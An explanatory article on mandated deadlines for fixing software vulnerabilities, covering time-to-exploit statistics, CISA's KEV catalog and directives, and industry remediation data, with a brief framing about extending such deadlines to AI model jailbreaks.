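# Mandated deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities, and whether they can work for AI models

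## What a remediation deadline does, and how fast attackers now move

A remediation deadline is the date by which a rule requires an organisation to fix a known security flaw in software or hardware. Governments, regulators and payment card companies set these deadlines because organisations often leave flaws unfixed long after the vendor has offered a fix, and attackers exploit the delay. Payment card rules allow a month for serious flaws, while a US directive of June 2026 gives federal agencies as little as three days for the most dangerous ones. Some lawmakers and researchers want similar deadlines for AI models. They are mainly concerned with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards against harmful requests. Developers fix jailbreaks rather differently from flaws in ordinary software.

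### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as running commands on a server without a password. Most begin as a programmer's mistake and go unnoticed, sometimes for years. A researcher who finds one will often report it privately to the maker and publish it after an agreed or announced period, which is called coordinated disclosure. A criminal or spy who finds one keeps it secret and writes an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability in an attack.

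Once the maker knows about the flaw, its engineers write and test a patch. Around this time the flaw usually gets a CVE identifier, a public serial number that databases, scanning tools and regulators use to track it. It also gets a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much harm could follow. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. The score does not predict whether attackers will exploit the flaw. The security company Rapid7 counted just over 18,100 flaws published in 2025 with scores between 7 and 10 in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026). Attackers had exploited 146 of them, or 0.8%.

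When the patch comes out, the user has to hear of it, find every machine that runs the product, check that the patch breaks nothing and then install it, often in the few hours when a machine can be offline. Remediation means removing the vulnerability from the system, usually by installing the patch and otherwise by removing the product. A user who can't do either right away may apply a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A common mitigation is to block outside access to the affected feature. The credit rating firm Moody's found that the median time to patch a known exploited vulnerability was 87 days, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

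Attackers can exploit a flaw at any point along this path. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) traced 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for the security firm Mandiant. Attackers had used 58% of them as zero-days, before the maker had released a patch. The rest were n-days, flaws that attackers first exploit after a patch exists. Attackers exploited two of those within hours of the patch, while another, CVE-2010-1871, was first seen exploited in 2019, many years after its fix. The makers mostly released patches promptly, in 59% of cases on the day the flaw became public. The average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, but cases such as a Windows flaw that went unpatched for five months raised that figure.

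Publishing a patch gives users a fix to install, but it also lets a skilled attacker compare the old code with the new and find the weakness. A user who waits to install the patch may therefore be worse off than before its release, which is why the first days after a release matter so much.

### Three clocks

Rules that people loosely call patching deadlines bind different parties to different acts.

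A remediation deadline for users gives the organisation that runs a product a number of days to install the fix. The clock may start when the patch is released or when an authority lists the flaw, and it stops when no affected machine remains. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, lists flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and gives each entry a due date.

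One kind of deadline gives a product's maker a set number of days to produce a fix, normally counted from when somebody reports the flaw. Coordinated disclosure works as a private deadline of this kind, because the finder tells the maker what day the details will go public, whether or not a patch is ready.

A reporting deadline is the latest time by which a maker or a user must notify somebody, usually an authority, of a flaw or an incident. A company can report on time and still be open to attack. The benefit depends on what the recipient does with the report. The recipient might warn other users, for instance, or add the flaw to a list that sets a deadline for everyone who runs the product to fix it.

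The deadlines for makers and users depend on each other. If a user's deadline expires before the maker has finished a patch, the user can meet it only by applying a mitigation or disconnecting the product. Even a patch released on time protects users only once they install it.

The most obvious purpose of a deadline is to set priorities. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability figures, counted 57,883 new CVE records in the first eight months of 2026, and no security team can treat all of those that affect its systems as urgent. Deadlines for a small number of them tell the team what to fix first. Deadlines also help security managers get the resources they need. Patching takes staff hours and downtime, and it is hard to show a finance director the benefit of preventing an attack. A manager who can cite a rule and a date can expect to get weekend overtime or an hour's outage approved.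 A deadline also defines how long is too long to leave a server unpatched, which would otherwise be a matter of opinion, so an auditor can count the overdue machines and ask who is responsible for them.

A deadline can do all of this even if it is slower than the attackers, but how much protection it provides depends on how quickly they exploit vulnerabilities.

### The figures on time to exploit

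Time to exploit is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. It is negative when attacks begin before the patch is released. The best-known series of estimates comes from Mandiant, now part of Google. Its analysts average the time to exploit across flaws for which they have a reasonably reliable date of first attack.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
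|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The values for 2018–19, 2021–22 and 2023 come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. The 44-day figure comes from xm4ch1ne's compilation in *The find-fix asymmetry*, and the 2024 figure from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) gave Mandiant's estimate for 2025 and took it to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

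Mandiant counted 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which attackers first used 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers exploited 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two n-days went more than six months before being exploited, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years.

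VulnCheck, a company whose list of exploited flaws is much longer than CISA's, measures time to exploitation from the day a flaw's CVE record is published instead of from the patch. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that 884 flaws showed their first evidence of exploitation during 2025, and that for 28.96% of them the evidence dated from publication day or earlier, up from 23.6% in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), also from VulnCheck, found that the share fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. But the median time between publication and evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

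Rapid7 measured how long newly published flaws take to reach the KEV catalog. The median dropped from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The sample includes only flaws with CVSS scores of 7 to 10 that entered the catalog after publication in the year under study.

Figures from the second half of 2026 support this. Rapid7's report on the third quarter found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on attack reports from working servers in 190 countries. Of 332 exploited flaws the company tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026, attackers tried to exploit 36% within a day of publication, a further 27% within a week and another 22% within 30 days.

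Other counts give much longer times. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 entries in the KEV catalog and found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation, with 46.9% taking more than a year. According to the summary in TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*, the intelligence firm Flashpoint put the average at 44 days for 2025, and more than 80% of its exploited flaws were n-days. Published answers to what sounds like the same question therefore range from minus seven days to 272.

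### Why the figures disagree

Much of the spread comes from which flaws each analyst includes. Mandiant's 2023 sample included only flaws disclosed that year, which leaves out slow cases such as a flaw disclosed in 2023 and first attacked in 2026. VulnCheck counts every flaw first reported as exploited in a given year, whatever its age, and 320 of its 884 flaws for 2025 were more than a year old. Heaton used the entire KEV catalog, which CISA opened in 2021 and filled with older flaws. A 2012 flaw added at the start counts as taking nine years to be exploited, even if attackers were using it in 2012.

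The early part of Mandiant's series has a related weakness. The 2020 study included flaws that attackers exploited in 2018 or 2019 even when the CVE was much older. In a sample of 60, one flaw with a nine-year gap raises the mean by more than 50 days. If the 63-day figure rests on that sample and Mandiant left such cases in, part of the fall since then comes from a change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

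A catalog entry's date records when somebody listed a flaw, as Zero Day Clock notes on its own charts, and the first attack may have come well before. Rapid7's figure, which fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, therefore depends on both how fast attackers moved and how fast CISA's staff listed the flaws. Part of the fall may also have occurred because flaws from 2025 had had less time than flaws from 2024 to be added late to the catalog when Rapid7 calculated the figures, unless the company cut both groups off at the same age.

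Jericho's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the dates used to measure time to exploit. Jericho works on VulnDB, Flashpoint's commercial database, and so is something of a competitor, but the objections hold up regardless. An earlier version of the scoreboard showed time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. It defined the measure in one place as the gap between CVE disclosure and confirmed exploitation, and in another as the gap between public disclosure and the availability of an exploit, which are four different dates. CVE records don't include the date a flaw became public, and a record can appear long afterwards, which makes an ordinary attack on a known flaw look like a zero-day. Few people kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, so the early years of the trend are based on little data. For 2024, the scoreboard listed 320 zero-days, while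 VulnDB listed 89 and Google counted 78 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*).

VulnCheck gave a similar warning about its 29% figure, noting that a flaw exploited on the day its CVE appears is not necessarily a zero-day, because a patch may already have been out.

Other errors make the measured time to first attack too long. Victims often never disclose when an attack began, and some attacks go unnoticed for months, so the true first attack may be earlier, but not later, than the first on record. Metrick and colleagues therefore regarded their intervals as conservative.

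A few very early attacks can make the mean time to exploit negative even when prompt patching nearly always works. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 180 days before it. The mean is minus nine days, but a user who patched within a week would have been in time for nine of the ten. Kutscher's reading does hold for Mandiant's sample, but because zero-days made up 70% of it in 2023, not because the average is negative. The latest drop in the mean, from 5 days to minus 7, probably reflects quicker attacks on patched flaws or longer head starts on a few unpatched ones, since the number of zero-days stayed roughly level. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

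Those 90 zero-days also help explain why one firm finds that most exploited flaws are zero-days while another finds that most are not. They would be about 65% of a list of 138 flaws, but only about 10% of VulnCheck's list of 884. The longer lists include many modest attacks, such as those on add-ons for website software. Content management systems made up a third of VulnCheck's additions in the first half of 2026.

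A more important limit for deadlines is that all these samples contain only flaws that attackers exploited, and those are rare. Garrity put newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of newly published ones in the first half of 2026. Press coverage and public exploit code are poor guides to which flaws attackers will use. Among flaws from 2023, 58% of those with press coverage and 72% of those with a public exploit or demonstration code had no known exploitation. The finding that attackers strike within five days therefore applies only to the few flaws they exploit. If a rule made everyone fix every flaw in five days, nearly all the effort would go to flaws that nobody was going to attack.

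The other limit is that the first attackers to exploit a flaw may hit only a few targets. North Korean hackers were using CVE-2018-4878, a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player, as early as September 2017, months before it became public. A Russian group began using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminal gangs within about a month. Mandiant's statistics count this flaw as a zero-day with a large negative time to exploit, but a bank whose most likely attackers were criminal gangs had weeks to act. Similarly, at least two groups exploited the SharePoint flaw of July 2025 before Microsoft patched it, and three more did so afterwards. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on them using only 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Part of that gap is due to which products VulnCheck runs, but it suggests that many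 exploited flaws are never used against most of the machines that have them.

### Whether AI is speeding attackers up

AI might speed up both finding flaws and writing exploits for flaws that are already public. Faster exploit writing matters more for a user's deadline, because it would leave less time to install a patch before attacks begin.

Vulnerabilities are being found in much greater numbers. CVE publications in the first half of 2026 were 45% above the previous six months, by Garrity's count. In its *New Report* (2026), Rapid7 logged 8,539 new high and critical flaws in the second quarter, double the 4,268 of a year earlier. In April, deSouza noted in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that general-purpose models excel at finding vulnerabilities without special training, and expected a dangerous period before software makers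 have used the same tools to fix their existing code.

The clearest measurements of AI models' ability to write exploits come from developers' own tests. In Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised by xm4ch1ne, the model went from a CVE record to a working exploit in hours, on its own and under controlled conditions. Jericho recalls that some of the most potent exploits used to take people weeks. That labour has helped protect organisations that patch slowly. In 2023 attackers quickly took up an easy flaw in a WordPress payments plugin once an exploit was public. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's firewalls, despite publicity and public exploits from the start, because a reliable attack had to work around several layers of memory protection. If a model can do that work in an afternoon, attackers will start to exploit difficult flaws about as quickly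 as easy ones, shortening the delay that deadlines have relied on.

Evidence from real attacks came later. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. In the first half of 2026, roughly 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two years before, so early exploitation stayed flat while the number of published flaws rose sharply. Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped relative to the evidence.

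That last test shows only that attackers do not favour flaws found by AI, many of which came from researchers working for the defence. An attacker can also use a model to try to write an exploit for any published flaw, whoever found it, and the test does not measure that. The evidence also changed after June. At the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) stated that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation as well as of discovery. The group, which shares the time-to-exploit series with Mandiant, had been cautious until then. Rapid7's figure of 71% for the third quarter is consistent with that statement, though it cannot separate AI from other causes. Rapid7 attributes much of the acceleration in 2025 to a criminal market in which some gangs break in and sell the access to others.

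### What a given number of days can buy

The figures allow a rough calculation. It is illustrative, and the inputs are round numbers. Suppose attackers have exploited 29% of the relevant flaws by day 0, which is VulnCheck's share for 2025. Suppose they get to the other 71% at a steady rate, so that half of those still untouched fall every *m* days; *m* is then the median wait. A user who fixes every flaw on day *D* beats the first attackers to a share of

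0.71 × 2^(−*D*/*m*)

| Median wait *m* | Fix by day 3 | Fix by day 14 | Fix by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 66% | 51% | 36% |
| 5 days | 47% | 10% | 1% |

No deadline, however short, gets past 71%. The benefit of shortening a deadline depends on how fast attackers move. Against slow attackers, cutting a 30-day deadline to 14 days gains 15 percentage points, and cutting it again to three days gains another 15. Against fast attackers, the same cuts gain nine points and 37 points. A modest cut is therefore mostly wasted expense against fast attackers, and a regulator has to either set a very short deadline or rely on something other than patching.

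The estimate of *m* depends on whose data one uses. VulnCheck's counts for 2025 show 80 flaws exploited within a month after publication day, 228 in the rest of the year and 320 later still, which puts *m* a little above a year. CrowdSec's counts put it between one and two weeks. Counted directly, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had not yet used after a month was 62% in VulnCheck's data and 15% in CrowdSec's. CrowdSec's estimate is probably more accurate for a new flaw in an internet-facing product, since CrowdSec monitors such machines. VulnCheck's is much higher partly because it includes many old flaws, and almost any deadline works against those if people meet it.

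The steady rate is also a simplification. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 379 of the 495 flaws were first exploited after the day they were published, 75 of them within 31 days. If that rate had held, only 7% of the 379 would have gone unexploited for more than a year, but 39% did. Attackers tend to exploit a flaw soon or leave it for a very long time, so fixing a flaw a day sooner helps more than the formula implies in the first days after publication, and less between, say, the second month and the third.

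A larger fault is that the formula measures a deadline against the first attack anywhere in the world. This understates the benefit for most organisations, because most are not among the first victims. CISA adds a flaw to its KEV list only after somebody has exploited it, so by the formula's standard every KEV deadline has failed before it starts. The whole value of these deadlines is in protecting organisations that have not yet been attacked. Suppose one organisation faces its own first attack at a median of 60 days after publication (an invented figure), again at a steady rate. Fixing the flaw by day 30 then beats the attacker 71% of the time, fixing it by day 14 does so 85% of the time, and fixing it by day 3 does so 97% of the time. The same reasoning applies to zero-days, as long as the patch arrives promptly and the early attackers targeted other organisations.

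Meeting the deadline helps early targets less, because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already broken in. Kutscher describes spies who install hidden software on network equipment. This software routinely survives ordinary repairs and has stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Such victims need an investigation as well as a patch, and meeting the deadline may falsely reassure them that they are safe.

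All of this assumes that users fix flaws by the deadline. If they take 87 days, the median Moody's found, and *m* is 30, the formula gives them about a one in ten chance of fixing a flaw before attackers first exploit it. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* compares fixing and exploitation times for 52 prominent flaws with complete timelines. It found that organisations were slower than attackers for 88% of them, though Qualys sells remediation tools and has an interest in that result. Attackers had weaponised half of the 52 before public disclosure, so no patching rule could have helped the first victims of those flaws. That leaves about 20 flaws that attackers exploited first because users were slow to fix them.

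## The KEV catalog and its deadlines, 2021 to 2026

Since 2015 the US government has used compulsory cybersecurity orders, called binding operational directives (BODs), to require its civilian agencies to fix certain software flaws by set dates. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues the directives and checks whether agencies comply. They apply to more than a hundred agencies, but not to national security systems or to some systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Companies, states and cities don't have to follow the directives, but many use CISA's catalog to decide what to fix first. Researchers can therefore compare organisations that have to meet the deadlines with organisations that know about them but aren't bound by them.

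### Deadlines by severity score

BOD 15-01, of 21 May 2015, covered critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet. The department scanned agencies' internet addresses and sent each agency a weekly report. The agency then had 30 days from the date of the report to fix the critical flaws in it. In April 2019 CISA replaced this order with *BOD 19-02*, which gave agencies 15 calendar days for critical flaws and added a 30-day limit for high-severity ones. The deadline now ran from the day the scanner first detected the flaw, so an agency that learned of a flaw from its weekly report could already have lost several days. From June 2019 CISA emailed agencies within 24 hours of a detection, which removed most of that delay.

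When an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a partly completed form listing the overdue flaws. The agency had three working days to explain what was holding up each fix, what it was doing in the meantime and when it expected to finish. CISA could then approach the agency's senior officials, but the agency faced no fine. CISA also reported every month to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, and worked with it to help agencies short of money or technical staff.

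This design was good for measuring compliance because CISA could rescan a system to check whether the flaw was gone. But its scanner covered only static public IPv4 addresses, and the directive did not apply to anything inside an agency's network.

There is little evidence of results from this period. CISA credited BOD 15-01 with "a substantial decrease" in critical flaws more than 30 days old, but gave no number. In June 2019, two months after the 15-day rule began, a department official thought it seemed to be working (FedTech, 2019). Both assessments come from the department that issued the orders.

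The larger problem was that the deadlines followed severity scores, which do not predict attacks. CISA later said that many flaws with critical scores were so complex that nobody had seen them used, while some of the most damaging attacks had combined several flaws with lower scores. An agency that spent its 15 days on the highest scores could easily be fixing flaws that nobody was exploiting before the ones attackers were using.

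### What BOD 22-01 required

In November 2021 CISA issued a directive, *BOD 22-01*, that tied deadlines to evidence of attacks. To enter the KEV catalog, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor. Published exploit code does not count as evidence of an attack. Beardsley, who ran the catalog at CISA before moving to the security company runZero, lists a fourth condition from the directive in *KEVology*. The flaw must matter to federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and some allied governments.

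Most of the evidence that attackers are using a flaw comes from security companies, researchers and other governments. CISA trusts a vendor's own statement that a flaw in its product is being used. When the claim comes from a news story or another company, analysts trace it to its source, and they leave the flaw out if they have any doubt. CISA says it aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of getting the evidence, though finding a remedy can take days if the vendor has not finished a patch.

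Requiring a remedy makes sense for a list that people have to act on, but it keeps some dangerous flaws out. Beardsley's example is CVE-2022-21894, a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus. It was still missing from the catalog in early 2026, although attackers had used it and the National Security Agency had published a guide to mitigating it. The mitigation takes some expertise, and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows. CISA also has reason to add entries carefully. Beardsley calls every listed flaw "a million-dollar bug" because each one creates work at over a hundred agencies. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is much longer, partly because it doesn't require its readers to act.

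By default, the directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a flaw whose CVE identifier dated from 2021 or later, and six months if the identifier was older. CISA could change either deadline if a flaw posed a grave risk. At launch the catalog held about 290 flaws, and around a third of them had the two-week deadline, according to NetSec.News' *CISA Issues Deadline to Federal Agencies to Patch Hundreds of Known Vulnerabilities*.

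CISA soon stopped following these defaults. Beardsley counted the days between listing and due date for all 1,488 entries in the catalog as of 14 January 2026.

| Days allowed | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7 | 16 | 1.1% |
| 7 to 13 | 24 | 1.6% |
| 14 to 20 | 199 | 13.4% |
| 21 | 985 | 66.2% |
| 22 to 179 | 7 | 0.5% |
| 180 or more | 257 | 17.3% |

Three weeks became the usual deadline, a week longer than the directive's default for new flaws. CISA also stopped giving agencies six months to fix old flaws. In December 2025, for example, it listed a 2018 flaw in Sierra Wireless routers and gave agencies 21 days to fix it.

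CISA rarely set deadlines of less than a week, and did so for flaws that attackers were using widely in common products. Of the 16 such deadlines, eight allowed four days, two allowed two days and six allowed one day. All six one-day deadlines date from July to September 2025. One was for the SharePoint flaw of July 2025, which CISA added on a Sunday and required to be fixed by Monday. It is the only one of the 1,488 flaws that CISA added at a weekend.

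By the end of 2025, CISA was setting one-week deadlines more often. Four of the last twelve entries that year had seven days, all for flaws in products from WatchGuard, Cisco, SonicWall and Fortinet, which make firewalls and other network equipment. Severity scores did not determine the deadlines. The SonicWall flaw got seven days with only a medium score, while a critical flaw in an ASUS update tool got the usual three weeks. In CyberScoop's *From two weeks to three days*, Beardsley describes how staff set each deadline by starting from a two-week baseline and adjusting it.

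Most entries in the catalog still had the same three-week deadline, although some were far more dangerous than others. Beardsley found that only 483 entries, or 32%, let an attacker take over a machine across the network without a password or any mistake by a user. Beardsley also checked the entries against the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attacks on a flaw in the next 30 days. The chance was above 90% for 547 entries and below 10% for 355. The ten lowest scores all belonged to flaws in Apple devices. Attackers tend to use these flaws against a few chosen people, such as journalists. An agency that fixed entries strictly in order of due date might update its phones before an exposed server. BOD 26-04, the June 2026 directive, was partly an attempt to sort the catalog by danger.

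CISA grants no waivers. An agency that cannot install a fix in time must take the product off its network, and CISA accepts isolating it from other systems as a form of removal. Agencies must also report the status of every listed flaw. Most reporting is supposed to happen automatically, through a dashboard that collects data from sensors on agency networks. Agencies without a working connection to the dashboard filed reports by hand, every quarter at first and every two weeks from October 2022. CISA must send a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the budget office and the National Cyber Director.

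The directive contains no penalty for lateness. CISA asks agencies having trouble meeting a deadline to contact it about other protections and a likely completion date, so the rule against waivers is less strict than it sounds. Compliance is also harder to check than under BOD 19-02, which stayed in force. The KEV deadlines apply to machines inside agency networks, which CISA's external scanner cannot reach. CISA depends on the agencies' own tools to check those machines, and an agency will not report a server it has forgotten about.

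### One entry, from listing to due date

On 29 December 2025 CISA added CVE-2025-14847, a flaw in the database program MongoDB, to the catalog. MongoDB mishandles a length value in compressed messages, so an attacker without a password can read fragments of the server's memory, which may contain passwords or other secrets. The flaw does not let the attacker change anything, and its severity was rated high rather than critical.

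The catalog record, which Beardsley reprints, is about a dozen lines long. It names the vendor and product, describes the flaw in two sentences and gives the due date as 19 January 2026. The "required action" is for agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, follow the directive's guidance on cloud services or, if no mitigation is available, stop using the product. The record lists use in ransomware attacks as "Unknown". It links to MongoDB's bug tracker and the National Vulnerability Database but has no list of affected versions that a scanning tool could read.

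An agency's security staff would start with the dashboard, which automatically marks known copies of a listed flaw. They would then have to look for copies it had missed. According to the record, other products may contain the same flawed component, so another vendor's package could include a MongoDB server. If a commercial cloud company runs a database for the agency, the company reports to the agency, which has to report to CISA. The staff must finish this search before they can test the update, arrange an outage with whoever depends on the database, and install it.

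The agency had 21 calendar days for all this. Excluding weekends and two federal holidays, New Year's Day and the deadline day of 19 January, it had 13 working days after the day of listing. An agency that still had one unpatched MongoDB server on its network on 20 January had missed the deadline, even if it had fixed fifty others.

Some vulnerabilities in the catalog are much harder to fix. Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many Java programs contain, affects hundreds or thousands of products, and scanners often miss it. Beardsley expects it to persist for years whatever deadline the government sets.

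### How many flaws organisations fix

The best recent figures on KEV flaws mostly cover organisations with no duty to fix them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on data from almost a hundred contributors, including security companies, insurers and police forces. In the year to October 2025, organisations had fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The sample covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws, up from 11. In the same year, exploiting a flaw overtook stolen passwords as the most common way attackers got in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

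An organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has dealt with every affected machine. Qualys gives the example of Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and still had about 15 a year after disclosure, so it had dealt with 96% of them without fully fixing the flaw. If an organisation has 14 affected machines and a 91% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others, it will fix all 14 only about 27% of the time. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with organisations fixing the great majority of machines.

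The 43-day median probably describes only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they fully fixed only 26% of flaws, there is no median time for the whole group, because most flaws were never fully fixed.

### The survival curve

Part of Verizon's evidence came from Qualys, whose analysts used 1.01 billion records from more than 10,000 organisations, covering four years, each from November to October. Each record tracks one KEV flaw on one machine, so a company with the same flaw on 400 machines contributes 400 records.

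From these the analysts drew a survival curve, which medical researchers use to show how many patients are still alive at each point after a diagnosis. Here the curve starts on the day CISA lists the flaw. Every week the analysts calculate the share of records still open, meaning that nobody has yet fixed that flaw on that machine. Fixes made before the listing count as fixes on day 0.

Unlike an ordinary average, a survival curve keeps unfixed flaws in the calculation. Suppose a team fixes 50 machines on the ninth day and never fixes another 50. Its median time to fix would be nine days, because the median counts only completed fixes. The survival curve would fall to 50% on the ninth day and stay there.

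| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Still open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Still open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The share still open after four weeks fell for two years, then returned to its 2022–23 level. The first column is a weak baseline because CISA had just opened the catalog and organisations were new to it. In a separate calculation for calendar year 2025, Qualys found that 33% of critical KEV flaws were still open after about 21 days, the usual federal deadline. If the directive had covered these organisations, they would have missed that deadline on about a third of their machines.

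Organisations closed 285.1 million records in 2023–24 and 480.2 million the year after, an increase of 68%. But the total number of records grew by 78%, so the share they closed fell from 96.4% to 91.1%, and the number still open more than quadrupled, from 10.7 million to 47.1 million. Fixes made before CISA listed the flaw rose by 30%, to 63.7 million, but fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of all records. The median time from detection to fix, counting completed fixes only, was nine days in both years.

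Qualys concludes that security teams have run out of capacity. Abbasi, in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that more staff and more of the existing tools will not close the gap, and that organisations need automated remediation, which Qualys sells. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a change in which machines were scanned. Qualys attributes part of the growth in records to wider coverage. If its customers began scanning previously ignored machines, those were probably harder to fix than the ones they already looked after, and the closure rate would have dropped even if no team was short of time. Qualys adds that the number of organisations grew only modestly, but that does not show how many more machines each one scanned. Verizon's figures don't show which explanation is right either, because they are partly based on the same data.

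The decline is probably real. Flaws listed late in a year had less time to be fixed before the records ended, so the 364-day figures are unreliable. But this hardly affects the 7-day and 28-day figures, which each got worse by about eight percentage points.

In each of the four years, 58% to 64% of records were still open a week after detection. In a passage that runZero quotes, Verizon's analysts suggested that this might be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for fixing flaws. Beardsley, who wrote runZero's commentary, took this to mean that no large organisation can realistically fix every KEV flaw in a week. The evidence supports that well as a description of what organisations now do, but much less well as a limit on what they could do, because the figure pools well-run and badly run organisations, and easy products with hard ones. Qualys compared fixing with exploitation for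 52 prominent flaws. The median fix took less than 14 days on laptops and other user devices, where updates are largely automatic, but 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches. In October 2023 CISA gave federal agencies four days to fix flaws in the same software.

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) shows a similar spread between products. Development tools had the largest share of machines with unfixed KEV flaws, followed by software for running virtual machines and for managing computers remotely. The share was above 50% in nearly every category.

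The Follina figures suggest that, for a flaw of this kind, getting organisations to meet a three-week deadline on every machine would have done more good than setting a shorter one without improving compliance. Qualys multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays vulnerable, which came to about 33,000 machine-days for the average organisation. About 36% of them fell in the month before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw and no deadline could have helped. Another 19% fell in the first 23 days after disclosure, and 44% came later, from machines that organisations were slow to fix. If every machine had met a three-week deadline, almost all of that 44% would have disappeared. Shortening the deadline further could have removed at most the 19%. Those early days may have been more dangerous, since spies and Russian military hackers were active then, but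 ransomware gangs arrived later.

These figures all predate the sharp rise in AI-found flaws in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* noted that Verizon had gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. The closure rate had already fallen when the number of new flaws was growing more slowly than it is now. If Qualys's explanation is right, the rate should have fallen further since, unless organisations have automated more of the work.

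### Federal agencies under the deadlines

CISA published figures on the agencies in 2023, when the catalog passed 1,000 entries. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley wrote that agencies had dealt with more than 12 million KEV findings since November 2021, over seven million of them in 2023. The share of KEV flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at the agencies. It had fallen by 31% among the state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that sign up for the same kind of CISA scans but have no duty to act on the results.

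These figures are useful, but they don't show how often agencies met their deadlines. A flaw fixed on day 40 counts as a success by the 45-day measure, although it was nearly three weeks late under the usual window. The post also omits the starting levels, so a 72% fall could mean a drop from 50% of flaws to 14%, or from 5% to 1.4%. The deadlines it gives, 15 days for internet-facing flaws and 25 days for others, match neither the text of BOD 22-01 nor the due dates in the catalog. The 15-day figure may have been taken mistakenly from BOD 19-02.

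The main outside study from this period was *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), by Bitsight, a security company that scans organisations' systems from the internet. It examined how long flaws went unfixed and how often organisations met CISA's deadlines. The sample covered 1.4 million organisations, according to The Register. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet a deadline, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. This is a relative difference, so agencies could still miss many deadlines. If other organisations fixed 40% of their KEV flaws on time (an invented figure), agencies would have fixed about 62%. The Register noted that CISA had admitted that agencies sometimes miss deadlines.

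Across all organisations in Bitsight's study, the median time to fix a KEV flaw was 174 days, against 621 days for flaws outside the catalog, according to The Record. Organisations in Qualys's data were much faster, closing about two-thirds of records within four weeks. Qualys's customers have paid for a tool that finds flaws and helps fix them, and many of Bitsight's 1.4 million organisations presumably have nothing like it. Bitsight's figures are therefore probably closer to what a regulator would find if it extended the KEV deadlines to every business.

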